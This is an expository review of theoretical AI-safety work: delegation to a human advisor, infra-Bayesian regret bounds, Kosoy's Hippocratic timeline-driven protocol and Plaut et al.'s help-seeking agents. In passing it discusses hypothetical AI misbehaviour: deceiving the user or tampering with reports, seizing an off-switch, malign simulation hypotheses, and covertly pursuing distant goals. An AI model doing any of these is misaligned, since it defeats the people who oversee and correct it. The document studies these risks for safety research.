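The probability that the agent suffers a catastrophe is of order n^(−1/4), which goes to zero as n grows, while the advisor's goes to one. The convergence is slow. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.43 at n = 30 and doesn't reach 0.1 until n = 10,000. The agent also starts with knowledge that the advisor lacks, because the theorem keeps the number of hypotheses fixed as n grows. With ten candidate codes, the agent only has to try those ten, but if all 2³⁰ codes were possible, it would have to search much as the advisor does.

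### Safety over a whole lifetime

Michael Cohen had shown, under some assumptions, that a certain agent becomes "benign" in the long run with probability 1. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, he explained that this left him unsatisfied because he would like an agent to be safe for its entire lifetime, though this seems very difficult to prove for any agent. Cohen imagines that someone has solved value learning, so the agent knows which observations are evidence of what humanity would want on reflection. Such an agent could presumably learn almost any set of values, depending on what it observes.

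Corrupted input is dangerous because it can mislead even a perfectly designed learner. If errors are rare, correct observations will eventually outweigh them, but by then the agent may have done permanent damage. A commenter objected to the title of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, arguing that Cohen had shown only that nobody yet has concrete results for value learning beyond asymptotic safety. The commenter thought that a good value learner should, with high probability, at least be close to optimal by some finite time T. Where there are traps, this bound would also be too weak, because it allows any amount of harm before T.

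Kosoy answered Cohen by describing delegation. The advisor protects the agent from the start, and the regret bound covers the whole run, so a fatal mistake on the first step counts in full. This guarantee is stronger than asymptotic safety, but safety is not certain because the agent may still discard the true hypothesis.

The answer also depends on how corruption happens. Clause (i) requires that the advisor's actions never lead to a corrupt state, so it covers corruption that careful behaviour can prevent. If a random hardware fault could permanently corrupt the agent's input on any step, every action would carry that risk, and no advisor could be locally sane. The catastrophe version allows such a risk in dangerous states, but not in safe ones, where the agent is supposed to spend most of its time.

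## Infra-Bayesian learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

The 2019 theorem's guarantee holds only if the agent's hypotheses include an exact description of both the environment and the advisor. An agent without such a hypothesis is in the same position as an agent that has already discarded the true one. Kosoy's later work replaces exact descriptions with partial ones that leave some of the environment's behaviour unspecified. Kosoy and co-authors have proved regret bounds for several learners that use partial descriptions, but these bounds don't cover agents that delegate.

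### Environments that no hypothesis describes

Realizability is plausible for a board game, whose rules fit into a short program. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider it unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. An exact MDP of the world would need an astronomical number of states. A hypothesis set that included an exact description of physical law would also be too large to work with, because the world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it.

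Other agents cause a similar problem even in a tiny environment. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and Alice assumes that Bob picks each move with some fixed probability. She can learn these probabilities and exploit them, but her strategy then depends on what she observes, so she isn't playing with fixed probabilities herself. If Bob learns in the same way, neither player's strategy is among the hypotheses the other considers. This is an example of the grain of truth problem, which Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. A strategy that does well against every opponent in some class may lie outside that class, and finding a natural class that avoids this remains an open problem. Realizability can also fail if another agent can predict what the learner will do.

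An advisor is another agent of this kind. In the 2019 theorem, each hypothesis assigns exact probabilities to the advisor's choices based only on the current state. A surgeon who becomes more cautious after watching the robot's last operation doesn't fit any such hypothesis, even if the surgeon never makes a fatal mistake.

Learning theorists have other ways to manage without an exact hypothesis. "Agnostic" guarantees assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best strategy in a given class, but Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning these guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data. Another approach uses approximate hypotheses and adds a term to the regret bound that grows linearly with the error. According to Appel and Kosoy, this typically requires a good approximation in every state, while realistic models are often accurate only in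 particular regions. An agent that must avoid traps needs protection in the unfamiliar states outside those regions.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) proposed infra-Bayesianism as a solution in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what the agent will observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions without assigning probabilities to them. The hypothesis is true if the environment's behaviour always stays within that set, however it varies.

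The agent judges an action by its worst-case expected reward. If M(a) is the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows after action a, then

value of a = the minimum of E_μ[reward] over all μ in M(a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Both the sets and this decision rule are older than infra-Bayesianism. Statisticians call the sets "credal sets" if they are closed and convex, where convex means that every average of two members is also a member.

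*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines that pay either 1 or nothing. On each step, machine 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change on every step and may depend on the agent's earlier choices. The worst-case expected reward per step is therefore 0.3 for machine 1 and 0.4 for machine 2, so the agent plays machine 2. Choosing between the machines by tossing a coin would guarantee an expected reward of only 0.35.

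A Bayesian agent can't act on the intervals alone because it needs a prior. With a uniform prior, it expects 0.5 from machine 1 and 0.6 from machine 2, so it also plays machine 2. If its prior puts all the probability on payout rates of 0.7 for machine 1 and 0.4 for machine 2, it plays machine 1 and may earn only 0.3.

The worst-case rule can lose reward when the environment is better than the worst case. If the machines always pay with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent loses an average of 0.3 per step by choosing machine 2. Even a long run of good payouts from machine 1 wouldn't change its choice, because its only hypothesis allows the machine to get worse at any moment.

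Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, since at least one hypothesis on the list must still be true. A designer could ensure this by adding a hypothesis under which each machine may pay with any probability from 0 to 1. But the worst-case value of both machines would then be 0, so that hypothesis would guarantee no reward. In general, a hypothesis that allows a wider range of probabilities is more likely to be true but guarantees less reward.

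### Updating without abandoning a plan

An agent that follows the worst-case rule can't simply apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Suppose a light will turn red or green. If it turns green, the agent receives 1. If it turns red, the agent must choose between a safe action that pays 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 or nothing. Its hypothesis contains two distributions and their averages:

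| Distribution | Chance of red | Chance that the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| μ₂ | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Before the light changes, a plan to gamble is worth 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.82 under μ₁ and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76 under μ₂, so its worst-case value is 0.76. A plan to play safe is worth 0.9 under μ₁ and 0.6 under μ₂, so its worst-case value is 0.6, and gambling is the better plan. But if the light turns red and the agent updates each distribution separately, the gamble's worst-case value falls to 0.1. The agent then takes the safe 0.5 and abandons its best plan, even though it had already considered a red light when it evaluated that plan.

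The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, which Aryal and colleagues call a scale and an offset. In the example, the scale becomes the probability the distribution assigned to red, and the offset becomes the expected reward from the green outcome that didn't happen. After red, μ₁ has a scale of 0.2 and an offset of 0.8, and μ₂ has a scale of 0.8 and an offset of 0.2. The agent therefore compares the same totals as before, 0.76 and 0.6, and gambles. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

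### What a regret bound promises

Kosoy's regret bounds use plain sets without offsets. Kosoy's post *linear infra bayesian bandits*, about the master's thesis behind the first of these bounds, lists extending them to the more general objects as an open question.

Let V(M) be the highest worst-case value of any action under hypothesis M. The regret over T steps is

T · V(M) − the lowest expected total reward the agent could get in any environment consistent with M

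Suppose the agent now has two hypotheses about the slot machines. Machine 2 pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 under both. Machine 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 under the "cautious" hypothesis and between 0.6 and 0.9 under the "generous" one. V is therefore 0.4 under the cautious hypothesis and 0.6 under the generous one. To keep regret low under both, the agent can start with machine 1 and switch to machine 2 only if machine 1's average payout falls clearly below 0.6, which would mean the generous hypothesis is false. Otherwise, the agent earns about 0.6 or more and doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true.

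Both hypotheses are true if machine 1's probability always stays between 0.6 and 0.7. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis then earns about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more.

A bound of this kind guarantees the agent a minimum average reward, but it doesn't show how close the agent comes to the best policy for the actual environment. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) describes this weaker notion of regret as a tradeoff of the approach. The usual standard for adversarial environments, which compares the agent with the best choice in hindsight, can be too demanding. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments in which regret by that standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

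The floor can be uninformative when there are traps. Suppose a designer models the a-safe world from the two-world example as a bandit, without states. Action a earns 1 if the agent has never taken b and 0 afterwards, so the set for a must allow both rewards, and its worst-case value is 0. Action b's worst-case value is also 0, so V is 0, and an agent that enters the trap immediately has no regret. A useful guarantee about traps needs hypotheses that distinguish the state before the mistake from the state after it.

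### The bounds proved so far

Kosoy's post describes the thesis as the first attempt to prove non-trivial regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learning, apart from a 2021 result by Tian and colleagues on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their result also applies here because an adversary that picks the worst distribution from a set acts like an opponent in such a game.

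*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* covers bandits that may have infinitely many actions. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month to control three symptoms. The probability of symptom A depends on the treatment and on an unknown constant for that patient. Symptom B may depend on the patient's history in ways that nobody understands. The probability of symptom C depends on the treatment and on four more constants, one for each combination of A and B. A hypothesis fixes the five constants but doesn't constrain B. Over N months, regret is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, measured against how well the best treatment would do if B always behaved in the worst possible way.

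The equations matter for this result. Kosoy notes that simple hypotheses that only limit the expected reward, like the intervals for the slot machines, often have poor regret bounds. But with finitely many actions, older algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve the √N rate.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a general framework that includes both bandits and episodic reinforcement learning. For the linear bandits, they reduce the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space, Z, from Z² to Z. They also prove a bound for robust MDPs, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, regret is of order

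H · √(S³AT)

up to logarithmic factors. Tian and colleagues' bound grows as T^(2/3), so the new one is better in the long run, but it depends more heavily on the number of states. With ten states, five actions and rewards on the same scale, it becomes the lower of the two only after about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

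Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case of the linear bandits, in which the actions and outcomes each fill a ball and the reward is linear. The algorithm maintains an estimate of which expected outcomes are possible for each action. In a simplified version, the learner repeats one action for n steps and averages the outcomes. If the average is consistent with the estimate, the average reward was at least about what the learner expected. If not, the learner widens the estimate, which by a volume argument can happen only about log n times. This version has regret of order T^(2/3). The full version stops repeating an action as soon as the evidence against the estimate is strong enough, which reduces regret to √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with this improvement.

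Small changes to the special case make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. One such change is to let the outcomes be probability distributions over a finite list, which is the natural way to describe the patient's eight possible combinations of symptoms. The problem is small with only eight combinations, but it gets harder as the number of outcomes grows.

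*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies set-valued hypotheses to prediction instead of action. The learner may give several answers at once, and its prediction counts as correct if one of the answers is right and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. For any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, of order √N or of order N, up to logarithmic factors.

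### An experiment with a dangerous machine

Aryal and colleagues implemented an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on two slot machines that pay with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, and instead prepared for the worst case.

When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure did equally well, but one whose prior was 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median loss of 39.6 compared with the best policy for the true world. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior lost only 0.4, because it used the better machine. Every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the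 experiment tests a badly wrong prior, not a missing true environment.

The infra-Bayesian agent's median loss in the mostly risky setting was 9.6. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, a single pull of the dangerous machine would lose the same amount on average, because it would do an expected 10 in damage and earn 0.4 in extra reward. This suggests that the agent typically learned which machine to avoid by pulling it once, which an advisor could have prevented.

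### What a delegation theorem would need

None of these works proves a delegative regret bound with infra-Bayesian hypotheses. Their learners have no advisor, and no mistake is permanent because the bandits have no states and the robust MDPs reset after every episode.

A theorem combining the two approaches would be valuable because the advisor is probably the hardest part of the environment to describe exactly. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a household robot can use fixed probabilities for objects but only sets of probabilities for people, whose behaviour may also depend on how the robot has treated them. Similarly, a delegating agent's hypothesis could require the advisor to be ε-sane and specify nothing else about the advisor.

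The safety check would have to change first. In the 2019 algorithm, an action passes if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Suppose one infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows two possibilities: action a is harmless and the advisor sometimes takes it, or a is fatal and the advisor never takes it. The advisor is sane in both cases. Because of the first possibility, the advisor "might" take a under this hypothesis, so a could pass the check even though it is fatal under the second. The check would have to require that the advisor take the action with positive probability under every distribution that each remaining hypothesis allows.

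With this stricter check, the agent might never stop delegating. Suppose the advisor takes action a with some probability between 0 and 0.2 under one hypothesis and never takes it under another. If the advisor never takes action a, both hypotheses remain possible no matter how often the agent delegates. Delegation would be certain to provide evidence only if action a had a probability above ε under every distribution in the first hypothesis. The agent would then still need to know something definite about its advisor.

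The information-gain argument would also need a replacement, because calculating the fall in entropy requires each hypothesis to give a single probability to each of the advisor's choices. Appel and Kosoy's substitute for Bayesian updating works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor who bets against the market's forecast. If the hypothesis is true, its bettor reliably profits when the forecast is far from the hypothesis's set of distributions. Because the algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, no bettor can keep profiting forever. With N hypotheses, the total squared distance between the forecasts and a true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 7.6, and a single step can add at most 1 to the total.

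This could lead to a bound on the number of delegations. Appel and Kosoy's learner discards any hypothesis whose total distance exceeds the limit. If two hypotheses clearly disagree about whether the advisor could take an action, the forecast must be noticeably far from at least one of them. Each delegation would then add to the total distance of at least one hypothesis, bringing it closer to the limit. Appel and Kosoy don't apply the method to an advisor, so a proof would still have to connect the number of delegations to the agent's regret.

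How these learners explore may be the harder problem. Kosoy and Pathak's simplified algorithm deliberately chooses an action if its current estimate allows no outcome for that action, because trying it is certain to be informative. A bad result in a bandit wastes only one block of steps, but a trap could eliminate all later reward, so the agent would have to delegate such an action before trying it. The proof would also have to cover a single continuous run in which states persist.

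## Alignment protocols built on delegation

Kosoy developed delegation as part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In the first version of the agenda, which Kosoy set out in 2018, delegation was the main answer to several safety problems. In 2021 Kosoy sketched a more ambitious protocol in which the user also reports how likely the task is to succeed. In a 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy revised the agenda and favoured an approach without an advisor.

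### What delegation was for

The agenda is to choose a guarantee first and then look for an algorithm that meets it. If the reward expresses what the user wants, a bound on regret also limits how badly the agent can fail the user. Kosoy regarded each algorithm mostly as a way to prove that some guarantee is achievable, and was ready to discard any of them. The argument for starting with proofs was that people may get only one attempt with a very capable system, and that without a theory they can't know whether experiments on weaker systems apply to it.

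Traps and corrupted rewards are obstacles to such a guarantee, and delegation was meant to deal with both. Kosoy also wanted to use it against a kind of malign hypothesis described by Paul Christiano. In this scenario, a superintelligence elsewhere simulates an AI's surroundings so closely that the AI can't tell whether it is on Earth or in the simulation. The simulator plans to make the simulation diverge from Earth later, and the AI, expecting this, does something beforehand that would be disastrous on Earth. As with other malign hypotheses, the AI would delegate at the critical moment, and the advisor's choice would show that the hypothesis was false. Kosoy acknowledged that the attack might still work if the simulator could make its hypothesis overwhelmingly more probable than the true one.

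Another use was self-modification, which can be irreversible. At first, the AI would only propose changes to its own program and explain each one in ordinary language, and the advisor would decide whether to accept them. Kosoy expected the explanations to be honest because the AI would give only explanations the advisor might have written. That depends on how well the AI has learned what its advisor would write, and on the advisor not writing persuasive but mistaken explanations.

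Kosoy compared the arrangement to a child who explores freely while a parent keeps it away from danger, but admitted that this only moves the difficulty, since humanity as a whole had no parent. Kosoy tentatively suggested that humanity managed without one because a small group can rarely ruin things for everyone, so history resembles learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. A commenter objected that people dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals and the threat of nuclear war by thinking ahead. The same discussion also covered long-term predictions, which are hard to test. Kosoy answered that where traps rule out testing, the AI has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgement.

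Kosoy also listed practical gaps in the theory. The advisor must be ready to take over at any step, which no person can do for a machine that acts a thousand times a second. Treating a block of steps as one action doesn't help much, because the regret bound grows with the number of actions, and with five actions there are about 9.8 million possible ten-step blocks. The theory also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it, but a human advisor will at least remember taking it.

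### Goals the user cannot reach alone

An AI is most useful for tasks that people do badly, but people's behaviour on those tasks reveals the least about their goals. In Kosoy's example, a sensible person refuses an offer to play chess against Garry Kasparov for $100. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from the refusal whether the person expected to lose, didn't want the money, or disliked chess.

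In Kosoy's proposed remedy, "Learning By Teaching", a human adviser gives advice and a human operator acts on it. The AI can watch both people or replace either one. For example, the task might be to match up the points of two networks that have the same structure, which the people can't always do themselves. The AI can guess what they want, offer a solution as advice, and see whether the operator accepts it, since people can often recognise a solution they couldn't have found. But bad advice might corrupt the operator, so the AI would also have to learn from the human adviser which kinds of advice are safe. Kosoy described this protocol but didn't prove a theorem about it.

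### A promise not to make things worse

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a criterion called the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not be expected, given the user's own beliefs, to make things worse than if the user had carried on alone. The argument for it is that a user who already has such an AI loses nothing by running it instead of continuing to think about other designs.

The formal version compares the two courses under each hypothesis υ in the AI's prior. Let V(T) be the value, from the user's point of view, of the situation after an event T that ends the experiment. For every such T, the AI must satisfy

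E_υ [ (E[V(T) with the user alone] − E[V(T) with the AI])₊ ] ≤ c

where c is a small tolerance and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Because of the (x)₊, a gain under one hypothesis can't make up for a loss under another. Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses equally likely, and the user alone would succeed with probability 0.5 under both. An AI that succeeds with probability 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other does better on average, at 0.55. It still violates the principle for any c below 0.15, because it loses 0.3 under a hypothesis with probability 0.5. The principle must also hold for every T, so if somebody switches the AI off halfway through, the user must be left in about as good a position as if they had worked alone.

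An ε-sane advisor must never take an avoidable fatal action, but the Hippocratic principle does not require this. If the user acting alone would have a 5% chance of disaster, the principle allows the AI to run a similar risk. An AI that always delegates to the user satisfies the principle perfectly, so the hard part is finding one that also helps.

### How timeline-driven learning works

Kosoy proposes Hippocratic timeline-driven learning for such an AI. The user has a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against malign AI. The user and the AI share one set of controls, and at each moment the AI decides which of them acts. The user keeps reporting a timeline, which gives the probabilities of success and failure by each future date if the user continues without help. The AI watches the user work and learns to predict what the user would do and what the user would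 report afterwards.

Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains why the AI can't simply copy any action it has seen the user take. If the user plays Russian roulette once and survives, the AI must not conclude that it may play again and again. It can't simply aim for the most optimistic report either, because it might get one by deceiving the user or tampering with the report. The protocol counts any such corruption as failure.

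The AI therefore acts as a quantilizer for short periods. For example, it considers what the user might do in the next hour and picks at random from the tenth of those courses of action that it expects to lead to the best reports at the end of the hour. No course becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the user's own policy, so if that policy has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the user or the report within the hour, the AI's choice has at most a 1% chance of doing so. The AI chooses the fraction and the length of the period so that the expected gain exceeds this risk, and it can repeat the process when the period ends.

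Suppose the user starts with a 10% chance of eventual success, and an hour of the AI's choices raises this to 12% if no corruption occurs. If the risk of corruption is 1%, the chance of success is still at least 0.99 × 12%, or about 11.9%, so the AI has helped. The same risk matters more when the user is already likely to succeed. At an 80% chance of success, it could reduce that chance by up to 0.8 percentage points, so the AI must expect a larger improvement before it takes over from the user.

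Kosoy explained in the discussion why the protocol needs a timeline instead of a single estimate of eventual success. Users want help with hard tasks, so they usually expect to fail in the end. Suppose a tenth of the user's possible courses end in real success and another tenth end with the user fooled into complete certainty. An AI that picked the best tenth by the final report might pick only from the second group. But a user who expects to fail eventually rarely expects to fail within the hour, so a better report at the end of the hour is probably genuine.

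### What the sketch establishes

The limit on corruption follows from the definition of quantilizing, and Kosoy had already extended quantilizers from single decisions to MDPs. The rest of the argument is informal. Kosoy calls the procedure a "feasibility proof", meaning that it suggests an AI can follow the Hippocratic principle and still be useful. The official definition of the AI doesn't mention quantilizing, and only requires the AI to maximise expected utility subject to the principle. Kosoy did not publish a regret bound for the protocol, a limit on how often the AI delegates, or a calculation of how much the AI must observe before it can take over safely.

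The missing calculation matters because the limit holds only if the AI knows the user's policy accurately, as with Kosoy's proposal to keep a delegating agent close to its advisor. Byrnes notes that the AI's beliefs about that policy will be inaccurate in practice, and says that a bound on the error would be enough for the proof. The bound would have to cover even very rare behaviour.

One commenter worried that the AI would pursue a distant goal through a series of moves that each look harmless. The example was an AI whose goal is to turn off the stars and which finds ways to do it that don't frighten people. Kosoy replied that the AI never plans towards a distant goal, because it chooses each short manoeuvre only for the user's report at the end of it. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that it relies heavily on the user's reports.

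The constraint also limits what the AI can achieve. In chess, it would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user considers good but could reach only with luck. Kosoy expected it to play much better than the user but worse than an unconstrained program. Kosoy thought such an AI might therefore be less competitive than an unaligned one, but might still be good enough.

### Users who must know their own odds

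A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the scheme still needs people to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of success. The commenter described Kosoy's method as solving the whole problem for people with many convenient properties, then removing those properties one at a time. Kosoy agreed, and called the assumptions of timeline-driven learning "weaker still" than those of the delegation theorems.

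These assumptions require less of the user's actions, but they require the user to report probabilities, which a delegating agent's advisor never had to do. In the example above, suppose the true chance of failure within the hour is 2%, not the reported 0.1%. The limit on corruption then rises from 1% to 20%. Even if the user's other estimates are right, the chance of success could fall to 0.8 × 12%, or 9.6%, which is worse than the user's original 10%. The user could take a long time to discover the error from experience. With a 2% risk per hour, the user has about a 13% chance of getting through a hundred hours without a failure, and if the failure is permanent, the user can't learn from it.

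Kosoy's formulation partly accounts for this by judging the AI according to the user's beliefs, much as the corollary to the first delegation theorem uses the advisor's beliefs. The AI can therefore satisfy its guarantee according to the user's beliefs and still actually make things worse.

### Byrnes's doubts about the proofs

Byrnes accepts that the protocol would be safe if the AI accurately predicted both the user's next actions and the user's later assessments, and if it affected the world only through its official output. (In case the AI could act through other channels, such as a flaw in its operating system, Kosoy had suggested running it under a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, though this is extremely slow.) Byrnes mainly doubts that a learning algorithm can make such predictions safely. Suppose the user is writing an article on AI alignment and is about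 to type a new idea. To predict where the idea will lead better than the user can, the AI must already have had the idea and worked through its consequences.

Byrnes thinks this requires an AI that actively searches for useful thoughts, as people do when they find a line of thinking rewarding. Such a system has something like goals before it produces any prediction, and it might find that taking control of its own off-switch helps it think. He also finds it suspicious that a regret bound seems to solve such problems simply because seizing the switch would score badly. He argues that if an algorithm can develop its own goals, no one will be able to prove a good regret bound for it without addressing that possibility explicitly.

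Kosoy compared the approach to cryptography, where a proof of a protocol's security covers every attack within the model, so nobody has to list them. The proof still takes a lot of work and depends on unproven assumptions. Kosoy agreed that a capable AI would need to direct its own thinking, and was trying to formalise this in a setting where the agent chooses which programs to run. In Kosoy's framework, an algorithm with its own goals appears as a malign hypothesis in the prior. Kosoy claimed that any reasonable learning algorithm must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior, but denied assuming that future systems will be Bayesian.

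Kosoy and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Kosoy is right that a proved bound would rule out bad behaviour through the official output without listing each kind, but as Byrnes points out, the bound has to be proved for the algorithm that people actually run. Nobody has proved such a bound for an algorithm capable enough to carry out the protocol.

### What replaced the advisor

The protocol in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy later renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would infer the user's goals by modeling the user as an agent, then pursue those goals more effectively. Each of its hypotheses describes which computations the universe is running. Under each hypothesis, the AI looks for computations that behave like agents and identifies the user among them, for instance as the agent that exchanges signals with it most directly when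 it first starts. It then chooses the policy that best serves the user's inferred goals, averaged over its hypotheses.

This approach keeps the first delegation theorem's aim of learning a goal from a person without seeing any reward. It also keeps the standard behind the Hippocratic principle, since Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the user's utility according to the user's beliefs. To protect against corruption, the AI now infers the goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing the user afterwards.

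The new protocol drops the exchange of control and the requirement to stay close to what the user might do. Kosoy presents this as an advantage because humans no longer have to understand the AI's methods. But according to the status report, a version of the Kasparov problem arises, because the AI could presumably infer goals exactly only from a perfect agent, whose performance it could not improve. The suggested solution is to give the AI more computing power than the user, so that it can pursue imperfectly inferred goals better than the user does. The protocol is still informal, and its alignment guarantee rests on conjectures.

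Without an advisor, the agenda needs another way to deal with traps. One proposed direction is to approximate the best Bayesian plan well, although this is NP-hard in general when there are traps, even with a few deterministic hypotheses. Another is to build an agent that learns about computations by running programs, most of which Kosoy assumes are harmless, and uses the results to plan better. Both could help an agent make better use of what it knows, but neither supplies the information missing in the two-world example.

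Of the approaches in the report, the "Expanding Safety Envelope" is the most similar to delegation. The agent starts with some actions that it knows to be safe and may discover others by exploring them. Researchers would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent could discover in this way. The approach doesn't cover the two-world example, where the agent doesn't know of any safe action before its first move.

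The Hippocratic principle remains only as a passing example. Kosoy thinks corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its designers modify it, is an unnatural concept and hard to formalise, but that weak versions such as this principle might be feasible.

### Delegation since 2023

The agenda is still active, and Kosoy was still recruiting researchers to mentor in January 2026. An update under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, apparently from late 2024 or early 2025, lists work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds, agents that reason about their own computations, bargaining between agents, and compact languages for describing environments, but it doesn't mention an advisor. Kosoy's recent posts, up to April 2026, include lectures on learning theory and papers on prediction and robust decision-making, but none about delegation.

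Delegation therefore seems to be dormant within the agenda, although Kosoy does not appear to have withdrawn it or announced its end. The gaps Kosoy listed in 2018, including the need for an advisor who is always available and the side effects of handing over control, remain open within the agenda. The more recent theorems about agents that ask for help come from Plaut and colleagues, who work outside the agenda, and these theorems do not require the agent to have a list of hypotheses about the world.

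## Avoiding catastrophe in online learning by querying an advisor

Kosoy's delegating agent decides when to ask for help by comparing hypotheses about the world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead describe an agent that asks when its situation is unlike those in which it has already seen the advisor's choice. Its only task is to avoid catastrophe. They prove that it can do this nearly as well as the advisor while asking on a shrinking share of steps, provided that the advisor's policy is simple enough. They also prove that no agent can do this if the advisor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

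### A product of survival chances

On each of T steps, the agent sees an input, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It then either chooses an action itself or queries the advisor, learns the advisor's action for that input, and takes it. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on step t if the input is x and the action is y, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

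Let π be the advisor's policy, x_t the input on step t and y_t the agent's action. The regret is

R = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

where both products run over all T steps. The agent's expected regret must be subconstant, even in the worst environment. A risk of one in a million per step looks negligible, but over a million steps it amounts to a 63% chance of catastrophe.

The agent never sees a payoff, just as a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely learns that no crash happened but not how likely one was. Since payoffs can't influence what the agent does, a single algorithm has to work for every payoff function that satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

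The guarantee is relative to the advisor's performance, so it holds even if the advisor isn't good. If the advisor would survive with a probability of 90%, the agent's probability of survival approaches 90% or better. If the advisor's chance of survival goes to zero as T grows, low regret doesn't imply that the agent is safe. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have an advisor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody qualifies, it may be better to avoid the application.

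For the conference version, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) changed the definition of regret to the expected difference between the logarithms of the two products. The change makes little difference if the advisor is nearly always safe. But if the advisor survives with probability 0.001 and the agent with probability 0.000001, the original regret is about 0.001 and the logarithmic regret is about 6.9.

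Under both definitions, the advisor's score depends on the inputs the agent meets, which can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a delivery robot can take a valley road or a mountain road. Turning onto the mountain road is safe in itself, but every later step there carries a 1% risk of catastrophe whatever the robot does. If the robot takes the mountain road when the advisor would have taken the valley road, its regret is zero, because the advisor would face the same 1% risk on the mountain. The model counts the risk of an immediate catastrophe but not the harm of moving somewhere more dangerous. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the model to rewards in MDPs and fixes this problem by letting the advisor follow a separate path from the same start.

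### Borrowing advice from similar inputs

Local generalization, the assumption that advice about one input carries over to similar ones, has an exact form. There must be a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′ and every step t,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Both payoffs on the left are for input x. The first is for the advisor's action at x, and the second is for the action the advisor would take at x′. On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, taking the advisor's action for x′ at x instead changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.01.

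If the advisor always picks the safest action, the assumption holds whenever each action's payoff changes gradually with the input. Suppose no payoff changes by more than L per unit of distance, and x and x′ are a distance D apart. The action borrowed from x′ is at most LD worse at x than at x′. It is the best action at x′, so it is at least as good there as the action that is best at x, which is at most LD worse at x′ than at x. At x, the borrowed action is therefore at most 2LD worse than the best action.

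Payoffs that change gradually with the input don't make local generalization safe if the advisor makes mistakes. Suppose action 0 always has a payoff of 1 and action 1 always has a payoff of 0.5, and the advisor takes action 0 for inputs below 0.5 and action 1 for inputs above. The payoffs don't depend on the input, yet an agent that receives the input 0.499 and copies the advisor's action at 0.501 halves its chance of survival. Local generalization also requires the two actions to be about equally safe wherever the advisor switches between them.

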